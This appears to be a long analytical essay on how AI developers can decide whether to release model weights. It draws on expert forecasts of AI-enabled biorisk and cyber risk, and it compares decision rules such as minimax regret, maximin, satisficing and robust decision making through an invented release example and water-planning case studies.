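The largest study of this kind on biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how each of thirteen possible advances in AI would change that probability. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The generalists gave similar answers.

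The experts also considered two protective measures in the influenza scenario. One required the most advanced models to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The other required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. This gives some support to hosted access, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from withholding the weights. The study combined closed weights with better safeguards, and screening would also hinder someone using an open-weight model.

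These percentages are annual probabilities for the whole world, whereas *p* is the chance that one release leads to severe harm that would not otherwise have happened. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points a year from AI in general. If one release were responsible for a tenth of this over five years, it would add about 0.6 points, and if it were responsible for half, about 3 points. With the example's scores, these two values would lead to different decisions, and the experts did not estimate how much of the rise a single release would cause.

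The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts, in which the median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spans a 200-fold range.

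### From test scores to expected harm

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that even tests designed to capture practical laboratory skill miss many real-world complications. A few researchers have still tried to estimate harm from test scores.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for one narrow danger, an epidemic started by an individual or a very small group. The model combines six quantities:

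- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share who could overcome the operational obstacles;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic;
- the number of people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti then supposes that a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza virus by ten percentage points, and that AI also helps them produce a satisfactory attack plan. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises less steeply, from 0.15% to about 1%, because Righetti assumes the newly capable graduates are less likely to attempt an attack than trained laboratory biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At about $8.75 million per life, the additional 12,000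 deaths represent a loss of roughly $100 billion a year.

A developer would need to correct that figure before comparing it with the benefits of a release. The figure describes AI in general before any protective measures, so the developer would again need to estimate its own share. The headline numbers are also medians, while expected value requires means. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples, the mean is about four times the median, which raises the estimate from 14,000 deaths to more than 50,000.

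Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Combined, these were fairly close to Righetti's, with the annual probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The agreement is weaker support than it appears because the reviewers had read a draft of the reasoning first, and some individuals gave ranges that did not overlap at all. Their uncertainty also grew through the steps of the model, from about tenfold for the number of capable people to a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for deaths.

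Hacking offers more data, but the results are not much steadier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models that link scores on two hacking tests to annual financial losses. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per success. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Language models acting as experts supplied estimates for all nine. For the ransomware model, the humans predicted a much larger increase in losses than the language models did, in places more than ten times as large. The human estimates were so skewed that the mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the results. The expected loss therefore depended heavily on a few extreme cases, which are the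 hardest to check. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Asking language models for the estimates is much cheaper, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a simulated panel ranked the tasks in the same order as one human panel, but its risk estimates were systematically higher and differed by an average of 12.8 percentage points. A correct ranking helps someone decide which danger to work on first, but it isn't enough for a break-even calculation, which requires accurate estimates of the risk itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking such estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved challenge and says human experts disagree too much to provide a firm standard. Even today's losses are uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reports that published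 estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime vary widely.

### The forecasting record

Forecasters have a mixed record of predicting what AI systems will be able to do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated progress on two other tests. Their median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench, a hacking test. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, it was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%.

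The biology panel made the same kind of mistake. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them.

Forecasts of what those abilities would achieve in a laboratory were wrong in the opposite direction. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict how many people would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.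 Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, expecting 40% of the AI group to succeed.

Expected harm depends on how soon an ability arrives and how much difference it makes. Forecasters predicted that several abilities would arrive later than they did, and in this trial they overestimated the difference. The first error lowers the estimate of expected harm and the second raises it, but we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

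The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what current models could do for a novice. But it shows how hard it is to estimate risk from a test score. The 2025 panel had forecast that the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI passed it, yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3%, and it fell only to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. The two surveys had different participants, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who had relied on the earlier forecast would have used a risk five times the later group's median.

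Forecasters can learn from laboratory trials and benchmark scores because the results arrive soon, but rare catastrophes provide almost no feedback. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of a decade without an epidemic is 97% by the lower estimate and 86% by the higher. After such a decade, someone who initially thought both estimates equally likely to be right would favour the lower one by only 53 to 47.

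Past cases are not much help either. Righetti notes that analysts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. He cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No single outcome could prove that forecast right or wrong. The worst cases may also be far worse than anything on record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as one that cuts off power to around 100 million people for about a week, some ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

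Accuracy on questions with known answers does not show whom to trust about catastrophes either. The respondents who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%, and they too disagreed widely with one another.

### A rough number or a hidden one

Even when the probabilities are this poor, a developer's choice of release policy implies a range for *p*. A developer who accepts the example's scores and opens the weights now is acting as though *p* were below 1.3%, and one who accepts them and insists on permanent hosted access is acting as though it were above 45%. Stating the range openly at least lets other people challenge it.

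Numerical forecasts are also easier to check than verbal ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives the example of a forecast that AI will increase damages tenfold. If losses then barely change, reviewers know that something was wrong with the forecast, whereas a prediction that damages will rise "significantly" could be defended after almost any result. A model with separate inputs also helps people find where they disagree. Two readers of Righetti's report might agree about laboratory skill and differ only about how many people would want to start an epidemic.

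This is a good argument for writing probabilities down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to choose a policy. If every defensible estimate of *p* lay between 3% and 30%, a developer could stage the release without worrying about the exact figure. But suppose three equally respected experts say 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median, 1%, favours opening now, while the mean, 3.7%, favours staging. A developer who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected value changes in proportion to *p*. Nine-tenths of that mean comes from the 10% estimate, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether to include that expert.

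## Comparing options by regret and worst case

Some decision rules don't require probabilities. A developer who cannot say whether severe harm has a 0.1% or a 10% chance can still compare how each option would turn out in each future. The developer might choose the option with the smallest regret, the least bad worst outcome, or an acceptable result in the most futures. In the invented example, these criteria lead to different choices, and small changes to the table can reverse those choices.

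Whichever rule the developer prefers, it makes sense to first discard any option if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on this step, and the hard part is choosing among the remaining options. All three release options remain, because opening now is best in the two milder futures, hosted access is best if harm is severe, and staging beats each of the other two in at least one future.

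### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret measures how far an option falls short of the best available option in the same future. For option *a* in future *s*, the formula is:

R(*a*, *s*) = max V(*b*, *s*) − V(*a*, *s*)

As before, V is the score, and max V(*b*, *s*) is the highest score any option *b* on the list reaches in future *s*. The developer finds the largest regret for each option and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

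| Future | Open now | Staged | Hosted only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small harm | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| An equivalent model is opened soon anyway | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Severe harm | 980 | 40 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **980** | **40** | **60** |

Staging has the smallest worst-case regret, 40, although it isn't the best option in any of the three futures. Planners often call choosing an option this way "least worst regret", and *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) describes the method as widely used in practice.

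One advantage of comparing options by regret is that people need not agree on the most disputed number in the example, the loss from opening the weights in the severe-harm future. Whether that loss is 300, 1,000 or 10,000 points, the regret from opening the weights is far above 40 and the developer still chooses staging. The same changes mattered a great deal in the expected value calculation. The score of −60 for staging matters much more here, and it assumes that the trial always catches the danger. If a small correction lowered it to −85, staging would have a largest regret of 65 and the developer would choose hosted access.

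Ignoring probabilities can also reduce expected value for a developer who has a view about them. A developer who is confident that the chance of severe harm is only 0.1% would give up 11.5 points of expected value by staging the release.

### Maximin

Savage was responding to the mathematician Abraham Wald, whose maximin rule compares only the lowest score of each option. The lowest scores are −1000 for opening now, −60 for staging and −20 for hosted access, so a developer following the rule chooses hosted access. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* quotes both men. Wald thought the rule reasonable when the experimenter has no probabilities to work with. Savage called it "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that in some cases no amount of evidence would change the decision.

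Manski gives a medical example. A planner must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse, and can run a trial first. Any policy that sometimes gives patients the new treatment will do some harm if it is worse. Under maximin, the planner therefore gives everyone the old treatment whatever the trial finds. Under minimax regret, if the new treatment could have any success rate at all, the planner does roughly what most people would do and picks whichever treatment has the better record. A developer who followed maximin would similarly keep a model hosted after any number of encouraging tests, unless those tests completely ruled out severe harm.

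Maximin can also recommend a reckless option. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a future in which every option does terribly. Suppose somebody else's model causes a catastrophe whatever this developer does, and the scores are −2000 for opening now, −2001 for staging and −2002 for hosted access. These are now each option's lowest score, so maximin recommends opening the weights because it scores one point higher than staging, despite the possible loss of 1,000 in the severe-harm future. The regrets in the new future are only 0, 1 and 2, so minimax regret still favours staging.

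Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they chose by the worst case and 0.329 when they chose by regret. The difference is modest, and real decisions are not randomly generated, but it suggests that choosing by regret wastes less.

### Robust satisficing

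In robust satisficing, the developer sets a floor, meaning the lowest acceptable score, and counts the futures in which each option reaches it.

| Floor | Open now | Staged | Hosted only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −100 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| −50 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 18 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

At a floor of −100, staging and hosted access tie for best. Hosted access is the sole best option at −50, opening now ties with staging at zero, and opening now is the sole best option at 18. Staging, the choice under minimax regret, is not the sole best option at any floor. Someone who saw the scores before setting the floor could therefore set it to justify either hosted access or opening now.

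Counting passes and failures also ignores their size. At a floor of zero, opening now and staging tie because each fails once, although one failure is a loss of 1,000 points and the other a loss of 60. The floor suits a decision with a real limit on harm, such as one set by law. It is less suitable if the developer simply thinks less harm is better.

### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose someone at the meeting proposes a fourth option, which is to withhold the model and spend the money on defences such as repairing critical software. It scores 0 in the small-harm future and −30 if a competitor opens an equivalent model anyway. In the severe-harm future it scores 30, because the defences also stop some attacks that have nothing to do with this model. The regrets become:

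| Future | Open now | Staged | Hosted only | Withhold and fund defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small harm | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| An equivalent model is opened soon anyway | 0 | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Severe harm | 1030 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **1030** | **90** | **60** | **100** |

The developer rejects the new option, whose largest regret is 100, but adding it still makes the developer switch from staging to hosted access. The new option raises the best score in the severe-harm future from −20 to 30, which adds 50 points to every other option's regret there. Staging's largest regret rises from 40 to 90, while hosted access stays at 60. The same switch would happen if the new option scored anywhere between 0 and 80 in that future.

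The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Charles Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) quotes him as feeling that "the presence of an undesirable strategy" should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski does not regard it as a virtue in itself, and replies that Chernoff relied on his own intuition and never explained why a reasonable rule must meet it. Others, such as the game theorist Ken Binmore, side with Chernoff.

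Stoye (2011) replies more constructively in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treating violations of independence as the behaviour that reveals ambiguity. As Anderson and Zachary summarise them, Stoye's axioms replace full independence with weaker conditions. One is that a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every future, some old option is at least as good. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition. The defence option affects the choice only because it is the best option in the severe-harm future. When a rejected option changes the result, reviewers can therefore check its scores in the futures where it is best.

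These replies work well for one person with an honest list of options, but less well when companies and campaigners help to write the list, because they can benefit from adding an option that nobody will ever choose. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best in some future, a suitable addition to the list can make that option the minimax regret choice. Opening now is the best option in the small-harm future, so its supporters could add a reckless option that scores 1,080 there and −1,000 in the other two futures. The largest regrets would then be 980 for opening now, 1,000 for staging, 1,020 for the reckless option and 1,040 for hosted access, so opening now would be the minimax regret choice. Nobody would believe the reckless option's scores, but adding the defence option also changed the choice, and its scores were believable.

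As with the longer lists, the ranking from the original list depends on which options it includes. Without the option of opening now, staging and hosted access would tie, each with a largest regret of 40. The developer therefore prefers staging to hosted access only because the list includes opening now, which the same rule rejects.

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) discusses reasons to exclude opportunities that have already passed and plans that nobody could carry out. On that view, a developer with no money for defences should drop the fourth option, while a government that could pay for them should keep it. The two could therefore disagree about whether to stage the release even if they agreed on every score.

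Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median option in each future instead of the best one. In the release example, the reckless option then no longer affects the choice, and the developer stages the release as before. The defence option still affects it, by producing a tie between staging and hosted access. No rule based on regret can fully solve the problem without using probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regret that satisfies independence amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

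Decisions can also depend on whether officials consider several releases together. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two projects costs 3 in one future if it goes ahead and 4 in the other if it doesn't. A rule that minimizes the worst-case cost would approve either project on its own, because 3 is less than 4. If officials considered both projects together, the same rule would approve only one, because that costs at most 4, while approving both could cost 6 and rejecting both could cost 8. An agency that used this rule to review model releases one at a time might approve two that it would not have approved as a pair.

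### A future that somebody left out

Suppose a supporter of open weights adds the missing future in which closed models entrench the power of a company or government. In that future, opening now scores 50, staging 30 and hosted access −400. The lowest scores across all futures are then −1000 for opening now, −60 for staging and −400 for hosted access, so a developer using maximin switches from hosted access to staging. A developer using minimax regret chooses staging with or without the new future.

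The supporter only had to get this future onto the list, not show that it was likely. The exact loss hardly matters either, since anything worse than −60 for hosted access would have been enough. People who could not agree on probabilities must now agree on which futures are plausible enough to include, which may be just as hard.

Britain's electricity planners have met this problem in practice. Each year the system operator recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter, weighing the risk of power cuts against the cost of unneeded capacity. In 2015 it valued lost supply at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt, then applied minimax regret to 19 scenarios and arrived at 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined this figure. Changes to the other 17 would not have affected it unless they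 made a scenario more extreme than those two.

They show that this holds generally. If planners choose a single quantity on a continuous scale, and the costs are well behaved, at most two scenarios determine the answer. If they choose *n* quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios do. Adding dozens of moderate scenarios may make the analysis look thorough without changing the recommendation.

The operator still uses the method but is moving away from it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) explains that the operator now describes more of the uncertainty with probability distributions, which leaves fewer separate scenarios for the regret calculation. To keep reliability at the level of earlier years, the operator added 0.4 gigawatts to the result for the winter of 2027–28, bringing it to 5.0 gigawatts.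 The panel supported the addition but called it ad hoc and asked for a more formal approach as the method becomes fully probabilistic. Electricity planners can estimate probabilities from long records of weather and demand. AI developers have no comparable records for catastrophes, so they have less reason to join the planners in returning fully to expected value.

A compromise is to use what people do know about the probabilities. Anderson and Zachary propose limiting the analysis to a range of probabilities and choosing the option that does best under the least favourable values in that range. In the release example, suppose everyone accepts that severe harm has a probability between 0.1% and 10%, with the rest split equally between the milder futures. Even with the defence option on the list, the largest expected regret is about 20 points for staging and more than 45 for every other option.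 Staging is again the best option, because the analysis no longer treats severe harm as if it were certain. People would still have to agree on the range, but that is easier than agreeing on a single probability.

### Searching around a best guess

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is a form of robust satisficing that starts from a best guess. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable outcome and asks how wrong the guess could be before an option falls short of that minimum. An option's robustness is the largest distance *h* for which it still meets the minimum at every value within *h* of the guess.

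In the release example, suppose the best guess for the probability of severe harm is 2% and the developer wants an expected value of at least zero. Opening now meets this requirement up to a probability of 5.7%, hosted access up to 42.9% and staging up to 44.2%. The guess could therefore be too low by about 4 percentage points before opening now fails the requirement, compared with about 41 for hosted access and 42 for staging. By this measure, staging is slightly more robust to error in the guess than hosted access, and both are far more robust than opening now.

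Moshe Sniedovich objects that the info-gap search starts from a guess that is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. Suppose defenders might need anything from 0 to 100 weeks to repair the flaws that a model exposes, and the best guess is 10. A short trial gives them enough time if they need 15 weeks or less. A long trial is worthwhile only if they need at least 8. The short trial remains acceptable if the guess is off by up to 5 weeks, and the long one only if it is off by up to 2, so an info-gap analyst chooses the short trial, even though it is acceptable over only 15% of the range and the long trial over 92%.

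Supporters answer that the guess is still the best information available, and that knowing how far it can be wrong is useful. They also argue that a worst-case search over unlimited uncertainty would find an unlimited disaster for every option. Sniedovich has shown that info-gap is mathematically a kind of maximin, applied to the neighbourhood of the guess rather than to the whole range. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), left info-gap out of their comparison of robustness measures because they considered this local search unsuited to deep uncertainty. They add that info-gap assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate in every factor.

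The method seems reasonable for something like the cost of running a trial, where a guess is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. It is much less useful for catastrophic risk, where expert forecasts differ widely.

### How often the rules disagree

McPhail and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters in three water-planning cases. The cases covered 72 plans for supplying water to southern Adelaide under 125 scenarios, 19 ways of operating Italy's Lake Como under 28 scenarios, and 11 plans for protecting the Waas, an imaginary stretch of the Rhine delta, under 3,000 scenarios. At Lake Como, a full lake helps irrigation but raises the risk of floods. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often the two agreed on which of two plans was better. In the table, "equal weights" means averaging the scores as if every scenario were equally likely.

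| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and equal weights | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

Maximin and minimax regret agreed on at least 89% of pairs everywhere except Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans failed completely in their worst scenario, so maximin gave them the same score. These ties account for much of the disagreement there. A developer using maximin could likewise be unable to rank several release options if they all ended in catastrophe in the worst future.

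Minimax regret and equal weights gave similar rankings in all three cases. They also agree in the release example, where equal weights give staging 11.7 points, hosted access 3.3 and opening now −293. This weakens the case for using regret to avoid assigning probabilities, since a crude assignment would often have led to much the same ranking.

Some measures disagreed almost completely. One of them adds up how far a plan falls below its own median result in the worse half of scenarios. For irrigation at Lake Como, it agreed with minimax regret on only 6% of pairs of plans. A plan that does equally badly in every scenario scores very well on this measure because its results never vary. People who call a policy "robust" may mean that it is steady, that it is seldom far from the best, or that it avoids disaster, and a policy can easily have one of these qualities without the others.

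Other comparisons have had mixed results. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lempert and Collins in which expected utility, a precautionary approach and a regret-based one led to similar results. They also cite a 2015 study by Herman and others in which two regret measures tended to agree, but the choice between regret and satisficing could significantly change which plan ranked best. A developer can't know in advance whether the measures will agree, but calculating several from the same table takes little extra work.

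### Matching the rule to the decision-maker

McPhail and colleagues recommend choosing a measure according to what the decision-maker needs. A city must have enough water, so its planners can use satisficing to find the plans that meet demand in the most scenarios. If they also worry about building expensive plants that nobody needs, regret is more suitable because overspending adds to a plan's regret. Planners should give more weight to extreme scenarios when the consequences of failure are worse.

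Satisficing suits a regulator with a legal limit on acceptable risk, provided the limit was set before anyone saw the scores. Minimax regret suits a public body that must answer both to people harmed by a release and to people denied its benefits, since either mistake produces regret. Maximin is easiest to defend for someone who could not recover from the worst outcome and would give up little by avoiding it. A company that could go bankrupt may be in this position, but the worst outcome for the company is not necessarily the worst outcome for society.

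People who apply a rule may also bear only some of the consequences, and they could choose a rule because of the answer it gives. The British panel points out that the electricity operator would lose some of its reputation in a blackout but pays nothing for buying too much capacity, so one would expect it to be cautious. A safety agency that is blamed for disasters but not for missed benefits has a similar reason to prefer maximin. A developer that earns money from a release while others suffer most of the harm has the opposite incentive.

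Reporting several rules together makes this harder to hide. For the release example, such a report could look like this:

| Rule | Original table | With the defence option added | With the power future added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Staged | Hosted only | Staged |
| Maximin | Hosted only | Hosted only | Staged |
| Satisficing, floor of −100 | Staged or hosted only | Any except open now | Staged |
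| Satisficing, floor of 0 | Open now or staged | Any except hosted only | Open now or staged |
| Equal weights | Staged | Staged | Staged |

Staging wins or ties in 12 of the 15 cells. That count is informative, but the cells aren't independent judgments, since the rules overlap and somebody chose which ones to include. The three exceptions are more useful because they show which assumptions the case for hosted access depends on, and people can debate those directly. The case requires leaving out the danger of concentrated power, and also either judging by the worst case or treating the defence option as a real alternative.

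## Testing release policies across many simulated futures

Adding one future to a table of three changed the choice under maximin. Robust decision making reduces this dependence on any one future by using a computer to generate hundreds or thousands of them. Analysts then use those futures to find out when a policy fails and how to improve it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

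### How the procedure works

RDM has five steps:

1. The people involved set out the decision in the XLRM frame.
2. A computer model scores each policy in every future.
3. Analysts look for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They show decision-makers what each policy gains on one measure and loses on another.
5. Everyone uses the results to revise the policies or propose new ones, which the analysts then test in the same way.

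An expected value calculation needs probabilities to rank policies. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts start with a proposed policy and identify what would make it fail, so people can learn from the results even if they disagree about how likely each future is. They can also change the list of goals or futures after seeing the results.

For an example small enough to check by hand, suppose a developer gives trusted defenders early access to a model that finds security flaws. The defenders need 1 to 10 months to repair the flaws, and a competitor will publish an equivalent model after 1 to 10 months. Counting in whole months, combining every repair time with every competitor date gives 100 futures. A policy fails in a future if criminals can download either model before the defenders finish the repairs.

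The developer first proposes to publish the weights after a six-month trial, whatever happens. This policy fails in 55 of the 100 futures. In 40 of them, repairs take seven months or more, so the developer's own release comes too early. In the other 15, repairs take six months or less, but the competitor publishes before the defenders finish them.

### Finding where a policy fails

A count of 55 failures tells the developer little about what to change. In scenario discovery, analysts look for a simple description of the futures in which a policy fails. They call this description a box, because it sets a range for one or more of the inputs. Two scores show how good a box is:

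coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

The next table scores three possible boxes for the six-month policy.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repairs take 4 months or more | 70 | 52 | 95% | 74% |
| Repairs take 5 months or more | 60 | 49 | 89% | 82% |
| Repairs take 7 months or more | 40 | 40 | 73% | 100% |

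The policy always fails if repairs take seven months or more, but a developer who watched only for that would miss the 15 failures that an early competitor causes. Starting the box at four months catches nearly all the failures but also produces 18 false alarms. *REDS* (2019) notes that statisticians call these scores recall and precision. It also calculates them on a separate set of futures the algorithm has not used, which guards against a box that only fits chance patterns in the sample.

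A good box is also easy to understand. A description with eight conditions might score well on both measures but be too complicated to be useful in a meeting.

Real studies have too many inputs to find the boxes by eye. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), analysts have traditionally used one of two algorithms. The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) starts with a box containing every future and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest density. In the example, PRIM would first remove the ten futures in which repairs take one month. None of them is a failure, so the density rises from 55% to 61%. Thin slices usually work better, although PRIM can then trim a range that it should have left whole.

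The alternative, Classification and Regression Trees (CART), divides the futures into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. CART often achieves better coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy work. PRIM produces a sequence of boxes, from broad to narrow, and the user can pick the one whose balance of coverage and density suits the decision. Newer methods choose each batch of model runs based on where more data would help most, which matters when each run is slow.

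### Revising the policy

The boxes suggest that slow repairs are the main problem. The developer could wait until the repairs are complete before publishing, or pay for more engineers to halve the repair time. Testing these revisions in the same 100 futures gives the following results.

| Policy | Failures | Average months until publication |
|---|---:|---:|
| Publish now | 100 | 0 |
| Publish after six months | 55 | 6 |
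| Publish when repairs are complete | 45 | 5.5 |
| Hosted only | 45 | Never |
| Publish after six months, repair time halved | 20 | 6 |
| Publish when repairs are complete, repair time halved | 20 | 2.75 |

Waiting for the repairs prevents 10 failures, and faster repairs prevent 35. Doing both prevents no more failures than faster repairs alone, but it lets the developer publish more than three months sooner on average. The table omits the cost of the engineers, which the developer would want to see before choosing.

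Hosting the model permanently fails as often as publishing it once repairs are complete, because the competitor causes every remaining failure under either policy. Even with faster repairs, the competitor publishes within four months in all 20 of the remaining failures. This developer could not prevent them by changing when it releases its own model. Someone would have to persuade the competitor to wait or find a faster way to protect the software.

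### A water agency's plan

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes a full application, for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency got slightly more than half its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. To serve a fast-growing population, it planned to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work under past climate conditions, but it had not examined how climate change might affect it.

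The researchers adapted an existing model of water flows and fed it weather sequences based on 21 global climate models. Winter precipitation in the region could rise by roughly 10%, but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. They also varied how quickly the agency finished its projects, how much water seeped into the ground, how much water new development used and how much imports cost.

The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the team concentrated on 200 futures in which precipitation declined. It counted the plan as a failure if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above the cost the agency could expect if its own assumptions held. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

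Using scenario discovery, the team found that high costs were likely only when precipitation fell sharply, climate change greatly affected the imported supply, and less water seeped into the local groundwater basin, all at the same time. This gave the agency a much more specific danger to plan for than climate change in general.

The team then tested eight revised plans. Four added new measures immediately and never changed. Under the other four, the agency would track its reserve, the gap between available supply and demand. If the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would save more water and capture more storm water. Adding this rule to the original plan reduced the failures from nearly 120 to about 30. Taking all the extra measures immediately eliminated almost all the failures.

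Early action looked appealing because the agency expected many local supplies to become cheaper than imports. RAND noted that acting early could also use up staff time and political goodwill, which the model did not include, and left the agency to weigh these against the risk. The agency used the results to explain the benefits of its existing plan to partners and to argue for the more aggressive measures.

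The team had set aside the wetter futures before counting failures, and had chosen the rest to cover the plausible combinations efficiently, so the 120 failures don't mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing. The useful results were the three conditions and the large improvement from a simple rule for updating the plan.

Analysts have since used RDM on larger problems. Lempert describes stress tests for the Colorado River, which seven US states share, that covered about 24,000 futures using the client's existing simulation model. Participants put together one group of measures that emphasised reliable supply and another that emphasised the environment. A further group contained only the measures in both. These shared measures were less contentious and limited the cost, but prevented fewer shortages. Follow-up work found that if the chance of a severe long-term decline in the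 river was about 30%, the whole list of measures would probably be inadequate. The states would then need more drastic changes, such as new pricing or water markets.

### What a model of an AI release would need

AI developers have no equivalent of the Colorado simulation. A useful model would simulate the developer's system, its competitors, and who has access under each policy month by month, then calculate the resulting harms and benefits. For hacking, it could use Murray and colleagues' formula for losses. Open weights might increase the number of attackers in that formula, while repairs would lower their chance of success. The marginal risk would be the difference between the model's results with and without the release.

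Some parts of this model could use measurements, but others would be mostly guesses.

| Part of the model | Available evidence | Mostly guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Test scores over time | How well scores predict what people achieve |
| Competitor's equivalent | Measured lag of open models behind closed ones | Whether the lag lasts, and how competitors react |
| Misuse | Threat reports, incident databases, simulated attacks | How many people would attack, and how often |
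| Defence | Counts of flaws found | How fast users install repairs |
| Benefits | Downloads and project counts | How much of the value requires the weights |

The lag is probably the best measured of these. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months is a reasonable starting range for hacking, though not for biology. Test scores are plentiful but less reliable than they look. Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes in prompting can alter the results and that tests may miss some of what a model can do. They also found limited guidance on how to use scores in a larger model of risk.

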